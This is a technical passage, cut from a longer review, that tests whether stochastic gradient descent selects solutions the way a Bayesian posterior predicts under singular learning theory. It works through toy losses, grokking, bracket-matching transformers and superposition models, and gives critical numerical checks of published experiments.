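Suppose every step adds fresh noise to the target, and let r be the difference between ab and the noisy target. The step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Multiplying out gives an exact rule:

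new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (a² − b²)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and label noise of standard deviation 0.5, a² − b² shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average. A run that starts at a = 2, b = ½ initially has a² − b² = 3.75 and a curvature of 4.25. After 2,000 steps, a² − b² is about 0.03 and the curvature is close to 2. Without label noise, r goes to zero as the network fits the target, and a² − b² stops changing once the run reaches the curve.

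If the target is zero, the curve becomes the cross, and the same rule draws SGD to its centre. In a run that starts at (3, 0), a² − b² falls from 9 to about 0.06 in 2,000 steps. In this case, label noise, equal noise and the posterior all favour the same degenerate point.

General results cover smooth sets of minima. Blanc and colleagues (2020) and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) showed that label noise makes SGD reduce the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures. Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora then derived the limiting motion along the zero-loss set for more general noise. According to Larsson, their proof assumes that this set is a smooth surface and that the loss curves upward in every direction across it. Then λ is half the number of those directions, so it is the same at every point, and the drift can lower curvature but not λ. The theorem does not cover crossings, where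 λ or m changes.

Since every point on the surface has the same number of curved directions, the posterior's weight near a point is proportional to one over the square root of the product of the curvatures in those directions, if the prior is flat. On the curve ab = 1, a short stretch at (2, ½) gets about 69% of the weight of an equally long stretch at (1, 1). This ratio doesn't depend on the number of examples, because the curvature enters only the bounded remainder of the free energy. Label noise instead moves SGD all the way to (1, 1), and the learning rate changes only how long this takes.

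With more than one curved direction, label noise and the posterior can favour different points. Suppose one point on a surface has curvatures 100 and 1, and another has 40 and 40. The sums are 101 and 80, so label noise favours the second point. The products are 100 and 1,600, so the posterior gives the first point four times the weight.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* warns that the preference for flat solutions depends on the model. It also distinguishes label noise that changes at every step from wrong labels that stay fixed. A network that memorises the fixed labels has zero error on them, so the gradient noise disappears and the drift stops.

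Noise can even draw SGD toward sharper minima. Ziyin and colleagues (2021) built a loss over two weights with two pairs of minima. In one setting, the curvatures sum to 7 at one pair and 13 at the other. The noise acts only on the first weight and vanishes when that weight is zero, as it is at the sharper pair. They prove that, with strong enough noise, if SGD converges, it converges to the sharper pair. Those minima also have lower loss, so the example does not show that SGD converges to sharper minima when losses are equal, but it shows that the location of the noise can matter more than curvature.

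The shape of the noise can also determine which of several solutions with equal loss SGD reaches. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies a network that learns to reproduce its input. Many settings of its weights do this equally well. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches each direction. When the noise differed between directions, SGD settled where the singular values of one weight matrix were the fourth roots of the noise variances, so a direction with 16 times the noise variance got twice the singular value. Weight decay pulled all the singular values toward 1. A posterior can reproduce the effect of weight decay through its prior, but if the loss and the prior stay the same, changing the shape of the gradient noise does not change the posterior.

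## Can SGD get stuck where a posterior would move on?

Gradient noise can carry SGD toward degenerate parameters, but both the noise and the gradient weaken as SGD approaches them. SGD may therefore stop at one degenerate parameter even if the posterior favours another.

### Vanishing gradients and vanishing noise

Take a model f(x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in the weights, the inputs have variance one and the targets y are pure noise of variance one. Leaving out constants, the loss is Q(w)². With a single weight, the gradient on one example is

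−2Q′(w) · x(y − Q(w)x)

The factor Q′(w) multiplies both the average gradient and the noise. If Q(w) = w, this factor is 1 everywhere, so the noise keeps moving the weight even at the minimum. If Q(w) = w², the loss is w⁴ and the factor is 2w. At w = 0.01, the average gradient is 0.000004, compared with 0.02 when Q(w) = w, and the noise from one example has a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 2. At w = 0, every batch has zero gradient, so SGD cannot move. SGLD can still move because it adds noise of a fixed strength.

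Corlouer and Mace (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, tested the consequences of this on models of this form with one or two weights by comparing the end points of many SGD runs with the posterior.

### Four small loss functions

The table lists their four losses. The λ values follow the usual definition, and w₀ is a constant that sets the distance between two minima.

| Loss | λ at the less degenerate minima | λ at the most degenerate minimum | What SGD did |
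|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | ½ | ¼ | Almost all runs moved to the most degenerate minimum |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | ¼ | 1/6 | No run crossed between the minima |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | ½ | 1/3 | Runs slid along a valley toward the most degenerate point |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | ¼ | ¼, with higher multiplicity | Runs stayed where they were in the valley |

For the first loss, Corlouer and Mace set w₀ = 1.8 and started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima. They used 10,000 data points, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01. The share of runs in the sharp basin fell exponentially, and within 500 steps almost every run was in the degenerate one. The posterior also puts more probability on the degenerate basin, though its shape differed from that of the distribution of SGD runs.

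The step size may explain this escape better than degeneracy does. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 200, even without noise. The loss as written has a curvature of about 336 at the sharp minimum, and the curvature there reaches 200 at w₀ ≈ 1.58. Consistent with this explanation, Corlouer and Mace report that runs escape once w₀ exceeds about 1.6, that batch size has little effect, and that moving the minima apart makes escape easier although it raises the barrier between them.

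With the second loss, runs that started near the less degenerate minimum stayed there, with or without momentum. The posterior eventually concentrates on the other minimum, but very slowly. The odds favoring that minimum grow as n^(1/12), so a million times as much data multiplies them by about 3.2. A barrier also separates the minima, and a Langevin sampler could also take very long to cross it. The two valleys are a better test because no barrier separates them.

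### Two valleys

In the two-weight models, the loss is zero along the whole line w₁ = 0, and the most degenerate point is the origin. For the third loss, the valley is curved in the w₁ direction everywhere except at the origin. Batch noise pushes a run off the line, and the gradient then pushes it back and slightly toward the origin. Corlouer and Mace started 1,000 runs on the line. The runs zigzagged inward, slowing as they approached the origin, and had not reached it after 5,000 steps. They conjecture that SGD and the posterior would both end up at the origin, given infinite time.

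SGD drifts toward the origin slowly, and the pull weakens as the weights get closer. At distance r from the origin, w₁ fluctuates with a variance of about η/B, which doesn't depend on r because the noise and the curvature weaken together. The average slope toward the origin is then 4r³η/B. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, a run that starts at r = 1 reaches about 0.91 after 5,000 steps and needs about 2.5 million steps to reach 0.1. Larsson's example x⁴y² has the same valley away from the origin, but there the noise is equally strong everywhere, and the pull toward the origin grows as 1/r.

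At every point along the bottom of the valley, the fourth loss has no curvature in any direction. Every batch has zero gradient on this line, so a run that starts there never moves. Runs that start beside the line barely move toward the origin. At w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1, the slope toward the origin is 0.0004, which moves a run by at most 0.02 in 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Corlouer and Mace found that the runs' distances from the origin stayed constant.

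The posterior only mildly favours the origin in this valley. A short stretch of the valley at distance 0.5 from the origin has twice the weight of an equally long stretch at distance 1. The weight near the origin, relative to the rest of the valley, grows only with log n, because λ is ¼ both at the origin and elsewhere on the line, and only the multiplicity differs.

The post's wording obscures this. It defines λ as twice the usual value and calls a point more degenerate if its λ is lower. But it later describes the origin of the fourth loss as having a "higher local learning coefficient (i.e., it is more degenerate)", which contradicts that definition. The two values of λ are also equal here.

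### Does this happen in networks?

Corlouer and Mace caution that their models are very different from real networks, and that large language models usually stop training before they converge. SGD also gets completely stuck only if no direction is curved. A trained network normally has many curved directions, so it resembles the third loss more than the fourth.

Parts of a network can still get stuck. Chen, Kunin and colleagues describe invariant sets in which a hidden unit's weights stay at zero even if the data support using the unit. Getting stuck can therefore leave SGD more degenerate than the posterior would be, as in this case, or less degenerate, as in the fourth valley.

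*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, a later paper by Corlouer and other co-authors, studies a simpler model. In these networks, the noise acting on a pattern in the data peaks before the network has fully learned the pattern. If the labels are noise-free, the noise then falls to zero and SGD ends at the same solution as gradient descent without noise. With label noise, the long-run distribution of each pattern's strength is approximately exp(−loss/temperature), as for a tempered posterior. These results assume that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the patterns, but experiments without those assumptions agreed qualitatively. SGD learned the patterns in the same order as gradient descent but took longer over each, so in these networks degeneracy delayed SGD without changing where it went.

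### Weights that slow down

If degenerate regions slow SGD, the effect should show in how far the weights travel. In ordinary Brownian motion, the average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (Chen, Qu and Gong, 2020) measured how far the weights of image classifiers moved between one step and a later one. In a 14-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.1, the squared distance grew faster than in Brownian motion for most of training, at least over longer intervals. After about 21,000 steps, it grew more slowly than in Brownian motion, as time to the power 0.78, which physicists call subdiffusion.

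Chen, Qu and Gong saw the same change in other networks, but at learning rates below 0.05 the movement did not become subdiffusive within 500 passes through the data. They attribute the fast early movement to a rough, fractal-like loss surface, and suggest that the slow late movement helps keep SGD in flat areas with good solutions.

*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) also reports that networks' weights keep moving long after performance has levelled off, and that the distance they travel grows as a power of the number of steps. It attributes the exponent to the optimiser's settings, the structure of the noise and the Hessian at the end of training. Its exact calculations are for linear regression, where the loss is quadratic.

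Subdiffusion can occur without singular points. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the noise is proportional to the Hessian. In a direction of curvature a, the squared distance levels off at about η/B after roughly 1/(ηa) steps. The total squared distance after t steps is therefore about η/B times the number of directions with curvature above 1/(ηt). If this number grows as t^0.78, the total grows at the rate Chen, Qu and Gong measured.

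### Diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker explain the slowing by degeneracy. They compare SGD to water seeping through soil, where the pores are the regions of low loss. Physicists describe such motion with a spectral dimension d_s, which measures how fast a random walker reaches new places. The volume it has visited after time t grows as t^(d_s/2). Hennick and De Baerdemacker take a known relation for porous media, put the local learning coefficient λ in place of the medium's fractal dimension, and get

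distance moved ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

If d_s equals λ, the weights follow Brownian motion. If d_s is smaller, because the weights can't easily reach all the low-loss volume, they subdiffuse.

They fitted this formula to small language models that they trained for another 1,000 steps, and to image classifiers that they fine-tuned, using SGD for the last 2,000 steps. The learning rate was 0.00001 in both cases.

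| Model | λ | d_s | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M (language) | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 (images) | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 (images) | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 (images) | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

The fits were very close, with r² of 0.98 or more, but they don't test the role of λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance and multiplied its slope by 2λ to get d_s, so any value of λ would have fitted equally well. Their prediction that d_s never exceeds λ therefore only requires the slope to be at most ½. An exponent of 0.004 means the distance grows by about 1% when the number of steps grows tenfold, so those image classifiers had practically stopped moving.

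Their runs on handwritten digits are more informative. They trained 50 copies of one network from different random starts. The estimates of λ ranged only from 18.4 to 23.8, while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5, so networks with almost the same λ slowed down by very different amounts. In favour of the theory, λ correlated strongly with the total distance moved when they used large batches and low learning rates, and this result does not depend on the fitted formula.

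λ probably cannot replace the fractal dimension either. A fractal dimension measures how volume grows with distance, whereas λ measures how volume grows with the allowed loss. A completely flat direction, along which a random walker can move freely, adds one to the fractal dimension but nothing to λ.

### A posterior tempered by accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker use the formula to derive a long-run distribution. They choose a length scale ξ over which to average out small irregularities in the loss, and define a diffusion coefficient

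D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

In a region where D is roughly constant, SGD's steady state is then proportional to exp(−γLₙ(w)/D), where the constant γ sets the strength of the gradient's pull. With γ = 1 and n examples, raising this density to the power nD and multiplying it by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. Within one region, the steady state is the familiar tempered posterior with D as its temperature. The new result is that this temperature depends on λ and on how easily SGD can move around the region.

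They tested this on a dataset of 512 points forming two interlocking half-moons. They trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, using SGD with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01 for 200 passes through the data, and sampled the posterior with SGLD. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's probability under SGD with its probability under the posterior. SGD gave one cluster a higher probability than the posterior did. After they corrected SGD's distribution with ξ = 0.5, its KL divergence from the posterior was only 0.009.

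This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the value of ξ that brought the theoretical distribution closest to the one SGD had produced, so they fitted the correction to the data it was meant to explain. They also started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, reasoning that the posterior concentrates there. These chains are unlikely to find posterior mass in places SGD never reached. Finally, the formula for D holds within one region, whereas the test compares several clusters.

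They also write that D is higher where λ is small, which is true if ξ is above 1 but not at the chosen scale. With ξ = 0.5 and d_s = 20, D is 2 for λ = 30 and 4 for λ = 40, so D is higher in the less degenerate region.

The derivation assumes that SGD reaches a steady state. In the conference abstract, Hennick and De Baerdemacker restrict the claim to plain SGD and to a steady state "if it exists". Each network in the half-moon test trained for only 800 steps. The theory doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. When Hennick and De Baerdemacker used Adam on TinyStories-1M, the fitted exponent was 0.57, above the theory's limit of ½.

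The most serious gap is in how Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat the noise. They assume it is proportional to the Hessian, then replace it with noise of equal strength in all directions. They justify this by showing that the difference becomes arbitrarily small for small learning rates and large batches. But the difference shrinks because all the noise shrinks. If the noise variance is 0.1 in a steep direction and zero in a flat one, it may fall to 0.0001 in the steep direction, but SGD still gets no noise in the flat one. In Corlouer and Mace's fourth valley, a run that cannot move would eventually reach the origin with the replacement noise.

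## Among solutions of equal loss, does SGD reach the one with the lower learning coefficient?

Toy landscapes show that SGD can stop at one degenerate point while the posterior favours another. In a real network the choice is often between whole solutions, such as memorising the training data or learning the rule behind them. If two solutions fit equally well, the loss terms in the free energy formula cancel, and the posterior odds in favour of the one with the lower learning coefficient λ are about

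n^Δλ

where Δλ is the difference between the two coefficients. With Δλ = 1.5 and n = 10,000 examples, the odds are a million to one. One can test this directly by training many networks from different starting weights and counting how many reach each solution. If SGD followed the posterior, almost no run would end at the solution with the higher λ.

The formula leaves out constants, such as the prior probability of each region and the number of equivalent copies of each solution. Odds of a million to one correspond to a free energy difference of 13.8, so constants that favoured the other solution by that much would make the two equally likely. Comparing the odds at two sample sizes avoids this problem. With ten times as many examples, the odds should grow by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, whatever the constants are.

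### Equal training loss and equal population loss

A network that has memorised its training examples and a network that has learned the rule can both have zero training loss, but their population losses differ greatly. The free energy formula concerns the population loss. If the memorising network's population loss is 0.1 higher per example, 1,000 fresh examples reduce its likelihood relative to the other network's by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the learning coefficient λ hardly affects the comparison.

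Comparing the two solutions by λ requires treating the fixed training set as the whole data source. Both solutions then have zero loss, and the posterior odds between them are about (nβ)^Δλ, where nβ is the factor that multiplies the loss in the tempered posterior. This λ describes the geometry of the training loss, which is also what the usual estimator samples. But λ/n no longer predicts the error on new examples, because the assumed data source contains only the training examples.

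Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is a natural test case because a single run passes through both kinds of solution with little change in training loss, and test accuracy shows which kind it has reached. A cleaner test would compare two solutions that agree on everything the data source can produce, so that their population losses are also equal. A bracket-matching task comes close to this.

### Different optimisers, different λ

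Entropy-SGD, which seeks regions of high local entropy, should find a lower λ than plain SGD if local entropy and λ are related in practice as the theory predicts. Lau and colleagues tested this in the first version of their paper. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, 1.9 million weights in all, on handwritten digits, 80 times with each optimiser. After 200 passes through the data, the networks trained with either optimiser misclassified fewer than one training image in 10,000. The estimates of λ were around 1,000, varied little between runs, and were lower for Entropy-SGD.

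The lower λ for Entropy-SGD is almost guaranteed, because its objective is nearly the same local free energy that the estimator samples. But if λ was only 10 lower at the Entropy-SGD solutions, the posterior favoured them by about 10⁴⁸ to 1 with 60,000 images, and yet SGD consistently ended elsewhere. Taken at face value, this is evidence against SGD selecting solutions by λ.

Two things weaken it. An extra loss of 0.002 per image would cancel odds of that size, and two networks with almost no classification errors can easily differ by that much in cross-entropy. The estimates may also be inaccurate, because they came from sampler runs of only 400 steps and tended to rise when the sampler ran longer.

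### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

In the ResNet18 experiments from the later version of the paper, Lau and colleagues found lower estimates of λ at settings that made gradient noise stronger. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9. The trends for learning rate and batch size were still there when they repeated those runs with momentum. The estimates were also lower when the penalty on large weights was stronger.

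These are effects of hyperparameters, and the ordinary posterior contains no learning rate. A tempered posterior whose temperature rises with the learning rate predicts the opposite trend at equal loss. Its odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ are (nβ)^Δλ, and a higher temperature means a lower nβ. For example, raising the temperature tenfold can reduce odds of a million to one to about 32,000 to one. A higher temperature shifts the odds toward the solution with the lower λ only if that solution has a higher loss, because the temperature reduces the weight of the extra loss. If the trend is real, it must come from small differences in loss or from SGD's dynamics, such as the collapse of units under gradient noise.

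The estimator could also produce the trend by itself. For the learning-rate runs, the sampler took 3,000 steps of size 0.0000002 from each set of trained weights. In a quadratic valley, that is long enough for the draws to spread fully only in directions with curvature above about 0.36. A direction with curvature 0.1 adds about 0.12 to the estimate and one with curvature 0.01 adds about 0.014, although each adds ½ to the true λ. The contribution of directions with small curvature is therefore nearly proportional to their curvature, so a learning rate that halved those curvatures would roughly halve their contribution to the estimate without changing λ.

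Lau and colleagues trained every network for 100,000 steps, so the one with batches of 1,024 went through each photograph 2,048 times, and the one with batches of 16 went through it 32 times. Part of the batch-size trend may therefore reflect how far training had progressed. The experiment also compares only the end point of each run and does not establish that any run could have reached either of two solutions.

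### Grokking as a move to lower λ

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. With p = 53, for example, 50 + 10 is 7. Each network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. The main experiment consists of 100 runs that differ only in their random seed, all with p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and a weak weight decay of 0.00001.

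The training loss fell sharply early on, while validation accuracy stayed poor. The estimate of λ rose to a peak during this delay, then fell as validation accuracy climbed, although training accuracy barely changed. The estimator used only training data, so the fall in λ was not an indirect measurement of test performance. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had reported similar results in a 2023 hackathon project on modular addition.

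SGD moved towards the solution with lower λ, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is a correlation over time. Weight decay was active in the main experiment and would also push SGD away from a memorising solution if that solution needs larger weights. The posterior odds also don't predict how long the move takes. If λ differs by 100 and nβ is 100, the odds favour the lower-λ solution by 10²⁰⁰ to one, yet SGD stayed at the other solution for a long time. The analysis uses λ only to rank the solutions and leaves the timing of the move to the optimiser's dynamics.

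Estimator error is a less likely explanation here than for ResNet18. If the weights on the memorising plateau are not yet at a minimum, the sampler can find lower loss nearby, which makes the estimate too low and would hide a peak rather than create one. The experiment also tracked the sum of the curvatures, which followed λ closely until the end of the transition. After that, λ kept falling to a plateau while the sum rose, so the estimate was not simply measuring curvature. The two could diverge in this way if weight decay switched off some directions and steepened the rest. A direction whose curvature rises from 10 to 100 adds 90 to the sum but almost nothing to λ.

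### The formulas give the opposite order

The basin-selection paper also derives λ for both kinds of solution, and these formulas do not support its account as they stand. For a network with K hidden units, they are

- memorising: between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK
- generalising: ½K(3p − 1)

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the learning coefficient is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for the generalising one, so the posterior would favour memorising.

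But the two formulas describe different situations. The memorising formula holds the hidden layer fixed at its random starting weights and counts only the output weights. Letting the hidden weights move would normally raise its value. The generalising formula assumes that none of the 1,024 units is redundant. It counts 161,792 directions that change the network's outputs, but this task has only 148,877 outputs to change (53 for each of the 2,809 possible sums), so the formula must overstate the number of such directions at this width.

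The paper remarks that if only some of the units are effectively distinct, their number replaces K in the generalising formula, which could resolve the discrepancy. The generalising solution's λ then falls below the upper memorising value if at most 343 of the 1,024 units are distinct, and below the lower one if at most 35 are. However, the estimates of the final λ grew in proportion to the network's width, which the paper takes as a sign that wide networks are not small ones with redundant units. Both can be true if the number of distinct units grows with width but stays below about a third of it. For now, the claim that the generalising solution has the lower λ rests on the estimates, not on the formulas.

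A wide network can always copy a narrower one by setting its spare units to zero, and each spare unit then adds at most p/2, or about 27, to λ. An active unit adds about 79 under the generalising formula. So if wide networks use all their units, SGD has missed solutions that have a lower λ and are just as correct. The linear growth of λ with width doesn't prove that they use all their units, because λ could also grow linearly, with a shallower slope, if the spare units were zero.

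### Two rules for matching brackets

In the bracket task from *Patterning*, a small transformer reads a string of opening and closing parentheses and decides whether they are correctly nested. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of both but is incorrectly nested, such as "))((". Two rules therefore give the right answer on all the training data, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks whether the two counts are equal. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

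The two rules agree on everything the data source can produce, so if the networks are equally confident, they should have equal population loss as well as equal training loss. The posterior odds then depend only on λ and the constants.

The idea of the experiment is to change λ by changing the data. George Wang and Daniel Murfet sampled weights around trained networks of both kinds and estimated, for each training string, how giving it more weight would change λ at that solution. They call this number a susceptibility. To steer training toward one rule, one adds strings that should raise the other rule's λ much more. From 30 networks they identified two types of string:

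- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They should raise λ for the nesting rule.
- "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal counts, with two parentheses too many of one kind, and the closing ones run ahead of the opening ones for much of the string. They should raise λ for the counting rule.

Both rules reject both types of added string, so the strings don't distinguish between the rules. Wang and Murfet measured λ for 15 existing networks on the new data mixtures, then trained 100 new networks on each mixture.

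| Training data | Measured change in λ | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | Rose at nesting networks, hardly changed at counting networks | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | Fell at both, much more at nesting networks | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. With more "almost equal" strings, a larger share learned the nesting rule. That was the intended outcome, but it came about unexpectedly, with the added strings lowering λ for the nesting rule and not raising it for the counting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the method, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may not be accurate for changes this large.

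This experiment comes closest in this section to showing selection by λ. The predictions came before the retraining, and in both cases the proportions shifted toward the rule whose relative λ had fallen. Estimator error is unlikely to explain the shift, since test accuracy measures it directly.

But the intervention changed the data, which affect both λ and the gradients that SGD follows. An "almost nested" string goes wrong only at the very end, where the count is off by two, so many such strings give a network practice in counting accurately. In an "almost equal" string, closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for much of its length, and a network that uses this to reject the string is doing part of the nesting check. A theory based only on what SGD learns first could therefore predict the same shifts. Separating the explanations would require strings that should cause opposite shifts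 under each.

If a mean accuracy of 0.310 means that about 31 of 100 networks learned the nesting rule, the "almost equal" strings raised the odds of learning it from 0.45 to about 1, a factor of 2.2. With 10,000 examples, the posterior odds would change by that much if the gap in λ changed by only 0.09, and a change of 1 would multiply them by 10,000. So unless the gap changed very little, SGD responded far more weakly than a posterior would.

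*Patterning* also includes an experiment on a language model with three million parameters. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the words in the training text that engage the induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it the first time. They then multiplied the weight of those words in the loss by zero, one, two or four. With zero weight the circuit almost never formed, and with extra weight it formed earlier and became stronger. This confirms that susceptibilities can identify the relevant data, but it provides little evidence about equal-loss solutions. Almost any theory of training would predict the same result, because removing the words that a circuit helps to predict removes most of the gradient that would build it.

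### Runs that end at the less favoured solution

The bracket networks trained on the original data are also evidence against selection by λ. They split 31 to 69 between the two rules, with most of them counting, so many runs ended at the rule with the higher λ, whichever that is. A posterior could produce this split only if the λ term and the constants almost cancelled. With 10,000 examples and equal constants, the coefficients would have to agree to within 0.09. Earlier work on the same task found that the proportions depend on the architecture, the regularisation and the random starting weights. Architecture and regularisation would also change a posterior, but the effect of the starting weights suggests that where a run starts helps decide where it ends, as one would expect if SGD goes to a solution it can easily reach and stays there.

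Zhang, Shang and colleagues found similar evidence in glass-like networks, which settled on memorising although generalising solutions had more volume. This counts against SGD as a sampler, but it doesn't directly test the odds formula because it concerns total volume, not λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 50 networks on handwritten digits, and their λ estimates spread over more than five units. At equal loss and 10,000 examples, that spread would correspond to odds of over 10²⁰ between the two extremes. Small differences in loss and errors in the estimates could account for some of the spread, but a posterior with equal constants would not give networks at both ends unless the losses differed enough to compensate.

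## Do sudden changes during training match the transitions the free energy predicts?

If one solution has a lower loss and another has a lower learning coefficient λ, the posterior concentrates on one or the other depending on the number of examples. During training, a network's loss often stays level for thousands of steps and then drops suddenly. Defenders of the theory suspect that these drops correspond to the posterior switching from one solution to another.

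### The critical sample size

Take a simple region with loss L₁ and learning coefficient λ₁, and a more complex one with a lower loss L₂ and a higher coefficient λ₂. Leaving out constants, their free energies are nL₁ + λ₁ log n and nL₂ + λ₂ log n. These are equal when

n (L₁ − L₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) log n

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size, at which the posterior switches to the accurate region. The switch happens at a larger n if the accurate solution has a much higher λ or only slightly lower loss.

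### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues tested this equation on a toy model of superposition, a small network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. The network compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the six:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. In each example, one of the six inputs has a random value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero.

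Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. At many points where the gradient is zero, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. Its loss is 0.06874, of which about 0.056 comes from the ignored input. In the 6-gon, all six arrows form a hexagon. These arrows are closer together and interfere more, but the loss is lower, at 0.04819.

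The learning coefficient λ here is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. At the 6-gon, only a rotation of the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions count and λ is 8.5. At the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss. This removes three more directions, leaving 14, so λ is 7.

With squared error as the loss, the loss difference is 0.02055 and the λ difference is 1.5, so n/log n must be about 73 at the transition, and the critical sample size is about 450. The model's Gaussian likelihood multiplies the squared error by one half, and including that factor raises the critical size to about 1,000.

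Constants also matter at these sample sizes. Chen and colleagues used a standard normal prior, which adds half the squared length of the weights to the free energy, about 6.38 at the 6-gon and 3.62 at the 5-gon. Including this difference moves their prediction to 601 examples, or to about 1,300 with the factor of one half.

To check the prediction, they sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that chooses its own path lengths. They ran six chains on each of ten datasets per dataset size, and classified each sample by counting the corners of the arrows' outline and the positive biases. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

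This is good evidence that the posterior makes the predicted kind of transition. The close agreement with 601 is less secure. If the sampler used the likelihood as the paper defines it, the comparable prediction is about 1,300, and the constants the calculation omits must account for the difference. The switch is also gradual. The paper's formula gives odds of about 14 to 1 for the 5-gon at 450 examples and 15 to 1 for the 6-gon at 750.

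### What SGD did in the same model

Chen and colleagues trained the network from 30 random seeds on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20 for 225,000 training steps. They started each run near a 4-gon, where the loss is high, to make transitions easier to see. Most runs had no transitions, but in the others the loss fell in steps and the estimate of λ rose at each step, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Every plateau matched a known polygon.

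The experiments also included 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. These runs levelled off at the same loss values, and the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimates of λ. At the most degenerate points the estimates were negative, so only their order is informative.

Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis based on these results. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves a network from one region to another, there is a sample size at which the posterior shifts between the same two regions. A shift in the posterior need not have a matching change in training.

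The table compares the transitions. A plus sign marks a polygon in which one unused input has a positive bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs that input's average value.

| Transition | Did SGD make it? | Evidence that the posterior makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon to 6-gon | No | Sampling shows it between 600 and 700 examples |
| 4⁺-gon to 5-gon | Yes | The formula puts it near 380 examples, where classification of the samples was uncertain |
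| 5-gon to 5⁺-gon | Yes | The formula puts it near 1,600 examples, where the 6-gon dominates |
| Four transitions between variants of the 4-gon | Yes | Free energy curves suggest them |
| Two other transitions between variants of the 4-gon | Yes | Inconclusive |

Sampling therefore confirmed only a transition that SGD never made. The evidence for SGD's transitions consists of free energy curves, most of which use estimated values of λ. The loss is also not analytic at the 4-gons, where seven of the eight transitions begin, so Watanabe's theorem doesn't strictly apply there.

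The hypothesis is also easy to satisfy. If constants are ignored, a critical sample size exists whenever the loss falls and λ rises, so any SGD transition with both changes counts as having a Bayesian antecedent.

The order of the transitions gives a stricter test. As n grows, the posterior first shifts to the regions that lower the loss most per unit increase in λ. Moving from the 5-gon to either the 5⁺-gon or the 6-gon raises λ by 1.5, but the loss falls by 0.007 for the 5⁺-gon and by 0.021 for the 6-gon. SGD moved to the 5⁺-gon. That move changes only the unused input's weights, whereas moving to the 6-gon also shifts the other arrows. At the sample size where the 5⁺-gon becomes more probable than the 5-gon, as the hypothesis requires, the formula makes the 6-gon more than 100 million times as probable as either, so almost none of the posterior is in those two regions.

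### Stages in small transformers

Larger networks have too many parameters to list their critical points. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead estimated λ throughout training and marked a new stage wherever the estimate levelled off. They studied a language model with about three million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its input.

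The language model's training had five stages. During the first 900 steps the model learned which words tend to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. In the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it built the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries using λ alone, so their match with changes in behaviour is informative. But they looked for these changes after setting the boundaries, and some measure of behaviour is likely to change in a long stretch of training. They call the Bayesian theory an analogy that guided their method, and say that a causal link between degeneracy and development has not yet been established.

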